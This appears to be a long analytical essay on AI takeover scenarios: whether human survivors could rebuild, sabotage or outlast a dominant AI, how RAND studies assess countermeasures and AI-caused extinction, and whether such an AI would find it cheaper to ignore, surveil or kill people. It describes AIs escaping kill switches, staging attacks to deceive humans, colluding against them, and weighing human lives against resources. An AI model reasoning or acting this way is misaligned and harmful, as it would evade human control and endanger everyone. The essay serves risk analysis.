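An AI might stop gaining ground because it had reached technological maturity and had little left to invent. Some machines are already close to their physical limits. Large electric motors turn more than 95% of the electricity they use into motion, so none will ever be twice as efficient. Computers can probably still improve much more.

The usual "low ceiling conjecture" is that AI will get stuck at about the human level or take a very long time to get past it. The commenter on Soares's post who doubted that a human-built rival could compete thought it might if the ceiling were slightly above the human level, and AI could reach it quickly but not go far beyond it.

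That seems right about the first decades, when a high ceiling would let the incumbent pull far ahead. The ceiling's height matters less over a much longer time, because any ceiling would eventually let people close the gap in technology. Suppose the AI reaches technological maturity after 50 years, and people would get there after a thousand if nobody interfered. They would be far behind for most of that time, but in the end they would know everything the AI knows. A low ceiling would let them catch up sooner, perhaps within years of rebuilding their first advanced chip factories, when the AI might not yet have prepared for a competitor of equal intelligence.

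A side with equal technology can still be much weaker, though. Luxembourg has much the same technology as the United States but could not fight it. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay cites the fact that national incomes tend to converge as evidence that technology and institutions limit growth. But a small country can catch up with a large one in income per person and still have a much smaller economy.

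Survivors who reached technological maturity in one valley, while the AI held the rest of the planet, could build the best possible factories, but only a few of them, and the AI would have millions. A limit on technology would not close this gap in resources. It may even make the gap permanent, because the survivors could no longer hope for an invention that makes up for their lack of land, energy and metal.

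Whether people could catch up therefore depends on why the AI stopped growing. If it had already claimed everything within reach, people would have no resources to grow with, and the 234-year calculation would not apply. If it stopped by choice, perhaps because it was unsure whether a more capable successor would share its goals, it might leave large resources unused. People could then catch up in both technology and output, unless the AI noticed and started growing again.

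### Copying the incumbent

People would not have to invent everything again if they could copy what the AI had already built. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workforce in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialised. The same change typically takes about 500 years without such help. Jehn uses the longer figure for recovery after a collapse, because the survivors would have no industrial countries to learn from.

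When China industrialized, other countries sold it machines and trained its engineers. Humans rebuilding after an AI takeover would also have an industrial power nearby, but the AI would have no reason to sell them machines or train them unless it needed human workers. Even then, those workers would learn only what their jobs required.

Even so, survivors could learn something by watching the AI from a distance. Jehn notes that inventions often wait for an idea rather than for the right materials. Europeans could have made wheelbarrows long before they adopted them. If survivors saw that the AI ran its machines on a new kind of battery, they would at least know that such a battery was possible.

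But copying gets harder as the gap widens. A good mechanic in 1900 could have learned a lot from a car made in 1930, but very little from a modern processor, whose parts are too small to see and which takes a whole industry to make. Survivors with machine shops could perhaps copy the AI's early robots and generators, but by the time scattered survivors had such shops, they might learn as little from the AI's current equipment as the mechanic would have from a processor. If the AI had reached technological maturity, its designs would at least stop changing, and people could study the same machine for generations.

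Survivors might also use machines they could not copy. The AI's discarded chips would be the most valuable find, because chips are among the hardest things for survivors to make. If those chips did a thousand times as much computation as today's chips on the same electricity, a few truckloads might replace a data centre. The AI's software, if found on them, would be less useful, since a working copy of the AI would presumably share its goals and side with it.

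A self-reproducing machine would be even more valuable. People bred cattle for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and they might be able to breed a captured machine in the same way. If they started with one, kept the machines supplied, and the number doubled every week, they would have about a billion after 30 weeks. But Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines might take their instructions from AIs, in which case a stolen one could sit idle until the incumbent AI told it what to build.

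## What a much weaker humanity could still do

Survivors who couldn't match or copy the AI's machines might still be able to break them. The AI would remain in control, but enough damage could slow it down badly or drive it out of some places.

### Why destruction can be cheap

People whose industry is a thousandth the size of the AI's might be able to destroy much more than a thousandth of what it owns, because destroying something can take far less work than building it. A carpenter can spend months building a barn that someone with a match can burn down in an hour. The barn stands only if nearly all its parts are in the right place, so there are many ways to ruin it. An attacker can also pick the weakest spot and the best moment, so a defender has to guard every spot all the time.

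Whether the AI would notice depends partly on how concentrated its hardware is and how quickly it repairs damage. If all its sites produce the same amount, the average share out of action is

share lost = (sites destroyed per year × years to replace one) ÷ number of sites

Suppose saboteurs destroy one site a year. An AI with ten sites that each take three years to replace would be missing three at any time, or 30% of its capacity. An AI with ten thousand sites that each take a month to replace would be missing, on average, about 1/120,000 of its capacity. If the AI also doubled the number of its sites every year, the share lost to the same sabotage would halve each year.

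The formula understates the AI's vulnerability in one respect, because some sites matter more than others. If every factory needs a part that only one plant makes, losing that plant stops them all. An AI that had just inherited human chip-making would have many such weak points until it built duplicates.

Even if humans wrecked the AI's factories, they would still have to destroy every copy of the AI that had the means to start again. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of destroying each copy, it would destroy them all about a third of the time if there were ten, but only about once in 38,000 attempts if there were a hundred. Humans could still defeat all the copies together by exploiting a flaw they shared, but the AI would have been looking for such flaws too, with far more computers, and it could keep some copies switched off and disconnected.

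An attack that needs few resources can also need a lot of preparation. If each step of a plot has a 5% chance of giving it away, about 77% of five-step plots would be completed unnoticed, but only about 8% of fifty-step plots would. Survivors would therefore have their best chance with small attacks, which do the least harm. Destroying hundreds of sites at once, before the AI could repair any of them, would take many people and many steps.

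The AI can also destroy things easily. People need crops and clean water, and they can't be restored from backup copies. If both sides were good at destroying things but bad at protecting them, the side with more spares and faster repairs would last longer. That would probably be the AI, except while it still needed human workers.

### RAND's study of last-resort options

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building kill switches for dangerous systems, but researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop an AI designed to evade them. A kill switch would be little use to the survivors of a takeover, because the AI in control would already have got past it. Research on what people could try after a kill switch fails is more relevant.

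*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to an AI that has escaped human control, has spread around the world or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer looked for responses that would work globally and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. The three he chose are damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. The study is a preliminary analysis, based on existing research, of what would have to be true for each option to work.

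Vermeer found the effect of an electromagnetic pulse on real equipment highly uncertain. The pulse would also cripple power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack on them and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed humanity's ability to keep fighting. If the AI could recover from backups or had surviving robots, people would have destroyed their own computers and electricity supply when they most needed them.

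Shutting down the internet would be very difficult because its designers gave it many alternative routes. A shutdown would also disrupt essential services. At best, it would stop the AI from spreading or coordinating, but it would not remove the AI from the machines it already ran on.

Vermeer thought the specialised AI programs were more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt the rogue AI down and delete it. To win, a hunter might need as much independence as its target, and people might then lose control of it as well, which would make it hard to distinguish from a human-built rival.

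He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He therefore considered it even more important to prevent such a crisis, and said that governments should plan and coordinate before one occurs.

Vermeer was writing about a superpower with its army, nuclear weapons and data centres intact. Survivors of a takeover would have far less. He suggests, for example, that a hunter program could have an advantage over a rogue AI because people could give it whole data centres, while the AI had to find computing power on machines it had broken into. After a takeover, the AI would have that advantage because it would control the data centres, and people would have to find computing power wherever they could.

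Survivors might have less reason to fear that attacking the power grid would hurt them too. Herders without electricity would lose nothing if the grid failed, but they would also have no way to bring it down. The people most able to attack it would be those who still had industry, and they would also suffer most from its failure.

Humans might still have options. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks both would probably be critical to an overall strategy. Local measures could matter a great deal in the vulnerable window, when the AI might still run in only a few places.

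### Wars that the weaker side won

Weaker sides have won wars more often than one might expect. The political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, since strong countries usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as unequal if that side was still at least five times as powerful. In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, and its share rose over time:

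| Period | Unequal wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate the weaker side's success, because the 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. When the weaker side did win, the stronger side had often just given up and gone home. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. North Vietnam won control of Vietnam, but it never came close to conquering the United States. The comparison is therefore more relevant to whether humans could drive an AI out of an area than to whether they could replace it.

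The best-known explanation for why stronger sides lose wars is that they lose the political will to fight. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the stronger side cares less about winning, because its survival is not at stake. As the war drags on, a tired public or rival members of the elite force its leaders to withdraw.

Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often fight as if their survival were at stake, and that Mack's argument can't explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. He thinks the combination of the two sides' strategies matters more. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or terrorising civilians, targets the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted nearly five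 years on average, compared with under three when they matched. Delay helps the weaker side largely because the stronger one loses patience, so political will is still part of his explanation.

The strategies he describes explain only some of the trend. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches rose from about 6% of unequal wars in the early nineteenth century to 22% in the late twentieth. If the weaker side's win rate in each type of war had stayed the same, that change would have raised its overall share of victories only from about 26% to 33%. He also acknowledges that many records of civil and colonial wars lack information on troop numbers or strategies.

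Mack's explanation doesn't apply easily to an AI, which has no voters and no conscripts who want to go home. If a group of AIs is in control, some might object to the fighting, as rival members of an elite do. A single AI would give up a place only if holding it took more resources than it was worth. Sabotage might achieve that at a poor mine in the mountains, but doing so would be much harder at a site the AI needed.

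Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide, people who support them, and an enemy that shows some restraint. When the Russian empire fought the Murids of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, its columns kept losing men to fighters who disappeared into the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery, and destroyed the mountain strongholds. In the South African War, Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender in 1900, and trust in British civility persuaded them to fight on. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children later died in British concentration camps.

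Arreguín-Toft notes that a strong state that turns to such methods risks opposition at home and intervention from abroad. An AI that ruled the world alone would face neither. If it cared slightly about human survival, it might hold back, but probably not when its power was in danger.

In *Who Wins?* (2012), the political scientist Sullivan distinguishes aims that a state can achieve by brute force from aims that require coercing the other side. An army can seize a mine by force, but getting the miners to work in it requires their cooperation. An AI with its own robots could seize what it wanted without needing anything from the people living there, but one that still relied on human labour would be in a position more like that of strong states that lost to weaker opponents.

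The comparison also leaves out technology, since it measures strength by population and army size. Even the most unequal of these wars were between humans of similar intelligence, and none of the weaker sides fought an enemy that could think thousands of times faster. The record is good evidence that greater resources don't guarantee victory, but I wouldn't use 28.5% to estimate the survivors' chances.

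### Once the AI has spread beyond Earth

As long as all the AI's hardware is on Earth, a worldwide disaster could in principle destroy it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how quickly a civilisation could spread far beyond its home planet. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and used a future humanity as their example. They assumed that engineers could eventually copy anything in nature and automate any task, an assumption that should hold at least as well for a superintelligence.

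Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. They assume that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector and that a tenth of the energy goes into launching material. On those assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart completely in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

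The swarm of collectors could then power the launch of small probes that copy themselves on arrival. Sending them to every galaxy within reach would take between 24 minutes and six hours of the Sun's output, depending on the type of probe. They could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or about 4.1 billion at 99% of light speed.

These launch times depend on a 30-gram self-copying machine, which nobody knows how to build. With a 500-ton machine, the launches would use between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's energy output. But an AI would not have to reach every galaxy to be safe from people on Earth. A single launch of the slowest type of probe with the 500-ton machine would use only about two minutes of the Sun's output.

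Once the probes had left, the AI could lose one planet to humans and still have a future elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. If other galaxies are similar, an AI that had sent probes to 116 million of them and then lost the solar system would lose roughly one star in thirty billion billion.

The AI would be fairly safe from removal long before that. A self-sufficient base on Mercury could keep running without the Earth, and people would need rockets to reach it. Scattered survivors almost certainly couldn't build any within 31 years. People with their industry intact might, but the AI would almost certainly notice a launch.

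The AI could become more willing to give up Earth if it moved most of what it owned elsewhere, because it would then be fighting a small, distant war, as in Mack's account of why strong countries withdraw. But it might still want Earth's metal, and it would have to consider what people might build there after it left.

A human-built rival might still be dangerous at this stage if it could launch faster probes. Suppose the AI's probes travelled at 80% of the speed of light and the rival's at 99%. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the rival's probes would get there first even if they left half a million years later. The AI could avoid this by launching its own probes as fast as physics allowed, or by keeping the rival away from the energy it needed.

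*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that some dangers could destroy even a civilisation spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space in a lower-energy state would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay on purpose, but a very low chance that it could do so with the resources of the Earth or the solar system. Human survivors would have only a small part of one planet's resources, and triggering vacuum decay would kill them too.

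One reader of the first essay replied that a civilisation with a single swarm of solar collectors around a star is virtually invulnerable unless we are very wrong about physics. Another suggested that probes flying apart at close to light speed could put part of a civilisation permanently beyond harm. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, because light can still catch a slower probe. But the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies beyond the reach of light, and nothing that happened on Earth afterwards could affect them.

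### Humans in a conflict among AIs

People too weak to threaten any AI by themselves might still affect which AI won a war. Suppose the AIs in control stopped cooperating and two of them were evenly matched, each doubling its output every year. Humans whose industry was 1% as large as either AI's could give their ally an advantage worth about five days' growth. If Christiano is right about how much a few days matter in a war, that could decide the outcome.

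Human help to one AI against another would matter only if the two were nearly equal. If one produced twice as much as the other, humans would have to produce as much as the weaker AI to close the gap. Scattered survivors could contribute almost nothing in either case, except perhaps information about their surroundings.

A weaker AI would be a more natural ally for people than the stronger one, because it would need their help more. It could give them machine designs that the stronger AI had withheld, and they could supply labour or a place to hide its hardware. After a victory, the AI would no longer need them and they could not enforce its promises, so their safety would depend on whether it wanted to keep those promises.

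If people offered one side in a war enough help to win it as an ally, the other side would have a reason to attack them. Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, ranks such a war first among the likely reasons for humanity to die after a takeover. An indifferent AI killing people for their resources comes last, below an AI with a particular wish that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. Even if people didn't take sides, an AI at war might seize their power stations or build so fast that it ruined the climate.

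The survivors might not even know which AI had attacked them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If several AIs were in conflict, one might stage an attack to make humans blame another, and the survivors would probably be the least able to detect the deception.

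Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is right, the conflict might end before humans could choose a side. Neither he nor Christiano gives much evidence about how long such a conflict would last. Its length would probably depend on how many AIs had similar abilities and how quickly the leader pulled ahead.

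The AIs might also avoid war by agreeing to divide the resources. Fighting would destroy things both sides wanted, so each could do better with a share that reflected its chances of winning. Human governments often fail to reach such agreements because they misjudge each other's strength or don't trust each other's promises. AIs might have fewer of these problems if they could inspect each other's software or jointly build a machine to enforce the agreement. But an AI could hide some of its weapons, and with industry growing so fast, one side might refuse a deal because it expected to be stronger in a month.

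Such an agreement could easily leave humans out. The AIs would have no reason to give humans a share unless humans were strong enough to upset the balance or one of the AIs cared about them. An AI with even a slight preference for human survival could offer the others a little territory elsewhere in return for leaving the Earth alone. However, the others would then know that they could get more territory from that AI by threatening humans.

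## Whether it is cheaper to ignore, watch or kill the survivors

An AI with no rivals left to bargain with would still have to decide what to do about the people it had defeated. It could ignore them, watch them or kill them. Watching and killing are both forms of suppression, and three quantities give a rough idea of when suppression is worth its cost:

- p is how far suppression reduces the AI's chance of losing to humans.
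- L is the share of the AI's future that it would lose if they won.
- c is the cost of suppression, also as a share of the AI's future.

Suppression pays when p × L is greater than c.

p is easy to overestimate because it covers only what suppression adds to the AI's ordinary defences. If those defences would stop 99 of every 100 human attempts, suppression can only help with the remaining one.

L is 1 if humans replace the AI altogether. If they can only delay it by a year, L is less than a billionth by Greenblatt's estimate, and suppression would have to use up an even smaller fraction to be worthwhile.

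### Three illustrations

The numbers in these three cases are invented, and L is 1 in all of them.

| Case | p | c | p × L divided by c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Suppress |
| Late | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | Suppress |
| Later still | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in a trillion | 1/1,000 | Ignore |

From the early case to the late one, the danger that suppression removes falls by a factor of ten million, but what the AI gives up to suppress people falls by a factor of a billion. This makes suppression a hundred times more worthwhile. So an AI might have almost nothing to fear from people and still have good reason to suppress them. Ignoring them is better only in the last case, where the danger is another million times smaller and suppression still requires the AI to give up as much as in the late case.

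A widening capability gap lowers both p and c. If the human population stays the same, c falls about as fast as the AI's economy grows, so ignoring people becomes the better choice only if p falls faster than that. This could well happen, since better weapons and software might improve the AI's ordinary defences much more than its output.

But p may stop falling, because the AI could be wrong about how safe it is. Suppose it calculates that unsuppressed humans have a one-in-a-quintillion chance of defeating it. Suppose it also thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case their real chance is one in a thousand. Their overall chance is then about one in a trillion, a million times what the AI calculated.

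The same kind of doubt applies to suppression, because the guards might turn against the AI, or people who would otherwise have stayed on their farms might start to resist. These dangers must be subtracted from p, and if they are larger than the danger that suppression removes, suppression isn't worth doing, however few resources it takes. This is most likely for an AI that still relies on human workers.

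Once the AI has spread to other stars, L usually falls as well, since people confined to the solar system could take only a tiny part of what it owns. But c falls by the same factor, because the guards use the same resources as before and the AI owns far more. An AI with a billion stars that guards the Earth is in effect using a little of one star's energy to protect that star, so the comparison comes out much as it did when the AI had only one. If people might build a rival that could chase the AI's probes, L stays close to 1 and the case for guarding people gets stronger.

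All this assumes an AI that weighs very unlikely outcomes strictly by their probability and doesn't neglect precautions that take few resources. Greenblatt observes in his notes for Redwood Research that human organisations are bad at acting on priorities that are tiny, need few resources and are unlike anything else they do.

### Killing or watching

Soares expects that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor those who try to subvert it, and he asks in *But why would the AI kill us?* why it would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. One commenter replied that he thought several superintelligent police per human would take little energy. The police could also run the humans' habitat and control its technical systems, so guarding would be only part of their work.

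The commenter gives no calculation, but here is a rough one. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a police AI needed only the 20 watts of a human brain, five of them would use as much power as the person they watched. Assigning five to each of eight billion people would take 0.8 terawatts, which is 4% of what humanity uses now and about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

Hardware like today's would need far more power. At a kilowatt for each police AI, the total would be 40 terawatts, twice humanity's present energy use. An AI that had just taken over could not supply that, but one that had captured the Sun's whole output would use only about one ten-trillionth of it.

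The commenter's estimate is therefore reasonable for an AI with industry across the solar system, but too optimistic for one in its first years of control, unless it has few people to watch. In those years, the AI could greatly reduce its surveillance by watching only chip factories, large computing sites and the people who know how to use them, but it would have to be sure it had found them all.

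Soares's objection is partly about energy, but watching also has to keep working. Even a tiny yearly chance that a plot gets past the guards adds up to a large one if it stays constant. But if the chance starts at one in a billion and halves every year as the AI pulls ahead, the total for all time is at most two in a billion, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. An AI that keeps extending its lead can therefore watch people indefinitely at little risk. An AI whose lead has stopped growing has more reason to kill them, and so does one that can't be sure its police will stay loyal.

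On the other hand, an AI that watches people can still kill them later. Killing them this year instead of next removes only one year's risk, as long as they don't become much harder to kill in the meantime. The commenter mentions that living humans might have some value for trade and science, and that the AI could not be sure how other powerful beings would respond to their deaths. Soares thinks an AI might recover part of the value of living humans by recording their brains before killing them and selling the recordings to aliens.

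Soares is probably right about an AI that has just taken over and is surrounded by working chip factories it cannot yet supervise, provided that it no longer needs the people who run them. His argument is much weaker for an AI with a large and growing lead. Killing the survivors might still save such an AI some resources, but so few that almost any other consideration could outweigh the saving.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

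Killing everyone may also be harder than Soares suggests. In 2025 Vermeer led a RAND study, separate from the one on last-resort countermeasures, on how an AI could cause human extinction. He and his team left aside whether an AI would want to. He writes in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

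Nuclear war would not reliably kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease came closer to killing everyone in the team's assessment, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

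The AI could kill the remaining survivors by heating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

The study's wording, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is more cautious than this may sound. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk. They called heating a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute to it. Extinction was not plausible in any of the scenarios unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it.

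Several of the obstacles described in the study would disappear after a takeover. The AI in the study has to gain control of chemical plants and persuade people to help it and keep its secrets. An AI already in control has the plants and much less need to hide what they make. It would still need a reason to want everyone dead and the ability to run without human support.

Critics of the study replied that an AI does not have to kill many people to take control. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. After such a surrender, the critics argued, an AI would have billions of years to do whatever it liked with the population.

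Rotterdam is a good example of how few deaths it can take to force a surrender, although the death toll leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the bombing. It is a weaker example of control that takes little effort, because Germany then had to police the Netherlands for five years.

The critics are alarmed that the AI has unlimited time, and they are right to be alarmed about the survivors' long-term prospects. But unlimited time also removes one reason to kill the survivors early. An AI that can kill people whenever it likes doesn't need to do it while it still depends on their power stations or while they can still shoot back.

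Killing the last survivors would also add little to the AI's safety. Finding 800,000 people in scattered hiding places would take many of the same sensors and patrols as watching them. Most would probably be living without industry, so they would be among the least dangerous people the AI could target. Poisoning the atmosphere would avoid the search, but the AI would then have to run its machines on a much hotter planet.

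### What a slight wish to spare people changes

The comparison so far applies to an AI that cares only about its own position. If the AI has even a slight wish to keep people alive, it has an additional reason not to kill them.

A reader of Redwood Research's notes gives the example of an AI that counts one person's death as a loss of 1 unit and a star it can use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for the AI as losing eight million stars. It would be willing to slow down its factories to avoid that, but it would give people no more than they needed to live.

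But by the same numbers, such a wish would probably protect people much less if they were dangerous. Suppose the AI hopes to own only the Milky Way, whose 250 billion stars would be worth 250 trillion units, and that killing people would remove the danger completely. It would then kill all eight billion if watching them left more than about a one-in-30,000 chance of losing the galaxy. If it hoped to own 4.1 billion galaxies of that size, it would kill them if the chance of losing everything were more than about eight in a quadrillion.

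The number of survivors matters too. This AI would value a million people only as much as a thousand stars, so with one galaxy at stake it would kill them if the remaining risk were above one in 250 million. Scattered survivors would be less dangerous than billions of people with factories, but the AI would also lose less by killing them. Its reason to spare them would not weaken in this way if it valued humanity as a whole rather than each person separately.

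The reader who proposed these numbers put the chance that training would produce such an AI at about 1%. The reader argued that if developers had made an AI care about humans that accurately, there would probably have been no takeover.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might still not keep the survivors alive. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing the originals. Greenblatt considers digital copies of human minds, which might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. Preserving the Earth would take more, though probably still under a billionth. Some people might welcome being copied, and Greenblatt does not count it as death for them. Either the imitation or the copies would satisfy the AI's wish and also remove the danger posed by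 the survivors.

Another commenter on Soares's post expects AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect other beings' boundaries. Such an AI would not create humans if none existed, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those already alive. It might also dislike assigning five guards to every person, which would make ignoring people more attractive relative to both watching and killing them.

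Christiano also suggests that an AI might spare the survivors in case it is in a simulation. People who might lose to an AI could promise that, if they won, they would simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI in control could not rule out being in such a simulation. If it thought the chance was even one in a million, the possible reward could easily be worth more than the trillionth of its resources that it would save by killing everyone. Soares finds arguments like this implausible but does not claim to be certain.

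The 2024 post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* tried to restart the debate between Soares and Christiano, which it describes as unresolved. Both have only informal arguments about what training would make an AI want. For an AI with a large lead, that uncertainty matters more than the resources needed to guard the survivors, which are tiny on every estimate.

### The inspection of Germany after 1919

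After the First World War, the Allies tried to watch a defeated industrial country without killing its people or occupying all its territory. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes how they disarmed Germany. The comparison is limited, because the two sides were about equally intelligent and advanced, and the Allies disagreed about how long to keep Germany weak. But Germany in 1918 was somewhat like survivors with their industry intact, because its defeated army was still in good order and the factories of the Ruhr had escaped destruction.

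The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. It banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft, and it allowed weapons production only in factories that the Allies had approved. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. About 400 officers and another 1,000 staff carried out 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927, and Germany had to pay the full cost.

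Much of Germany's disarmament worked. It was slow at first but sped up in 1921 after the Allies jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles, more than 100,000 machine guns and over 13,000 aircraft. A later round of more than 2,000 inspections found that it had complied with the terms in 95% of cases.

But the inspectors started with poor information. Germany had demobilised before they arrived, so nobody knew how many weapons there had been, and the treaty didn't define war material clearly enough to settle what to do about things like sporting rifles. They found 600 hidden gun barrels at one plant in Saxony. They paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped to find, and claimed to have received 20 million denunciations in a country of about 60 million people.

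More serious evasion took place where the inspectors could not go. The German army secretly arranged with the Soviet Union, which wanted German technology, to build tanks, experiment with poison gas and train pilots at Soviet sites. Submarine crews trained in Spain, Finland and the Netherlands.

German engineers also exploited gaps in the treaty. It limited new armoured ships to 10,000 tons but did not limit the size of their guns or Germany's military spending. So the navy paid for new designs and got fast, heavily armed "pocket battleships". Tanner thinks it is debatable how much the violations of the 1920s contributed to German strength in the late 1930s, but he considers this continued research and testing more important than the illegally trained troops.

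The inspections ended because Allied support for them weakened. France wanted to use them to keep Germany weak permanently, while Britain and the United States wanted a limited period of control, after which Germany could rejoin the other powers. The American Senate then refused to ratify the treaty, and the United States sent no inspectors. In 1923 a change in the voting rules gave Britain a veto over the inspectors' work, and inspections slowed considerably. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr that year in a dispute over reparations, and German resistance stopped most inspections for almost two years.

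Relations improved after the Locarno Pact of 1925, and in late 1926 the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors. Days earlier, a British newspaper had revealed that the German army was making warplanes and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Time's *International*, a report from the period, says Marshal Foch of France announced that Germany had fully met its obligations, and adds "That is not true." According to the report, the Allies had decided that Germany was weak enough for France to be safe.

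An AI ruling alone would have few of these political problems. It would have no allies to quarrel with and no parliament that could recall its inspectors, and survivors would have no foreign country to train in. It could also use far more guards. The Allies had roughly one inspector or assistant for every 40,000 Germans, while the commenter on Soares's post imagines several guards for each person.

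Several AIs ruling together could repeat the Allies' experience more closely. Some might want to keep humans weak forever while others wanted to use them. An AI that was losing power to the others might hide a human laboratory in return for its help, much as the Soviet Union did for Germany.

Like the inspectors, even an AI ruling alone would lack information, at least early on. It would not know exactly how many advanced chips existed before the takeover or where they had all gone. Chips are also harder to classify than tanks, because the same processor can run a hospital scanner or help train a rival AI.

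The AI would also face something like the pocket battleship problem. If it limited how much computing power people could own but let them keep studying algorithms, they might learn to do more with what they had. To prevent that, it would have to monitor people's research as well as what they built.

Policing the survivors might also create some of the resistance it was meant to prevent. The German general Wilhelm Groener argued in 1933 that the Treaty of Versailles's ban on conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. He had an obvious interest in blaming the treaty, but Tanner also concludes that the humiliation of the inspections did more long-term harm than the disarmament did good. Resentment matters much less to an AI that can watch everyone closely, but it could give a weak AI that needed people to run its factories a good reason to interfere as little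 as possible.

The Allies gave up inspecting Germany because the danger seemed small at the time and continued inspection meant bad relations with a country that Britain especially wanted as a partner. Money was not the reason, since Germany was paying. Ten years later German troops marched back into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. An AI that stopped watching the survivors because they were harmless at the moment could make the same mistake, though if they were herders it would probably have centuries to correct it.
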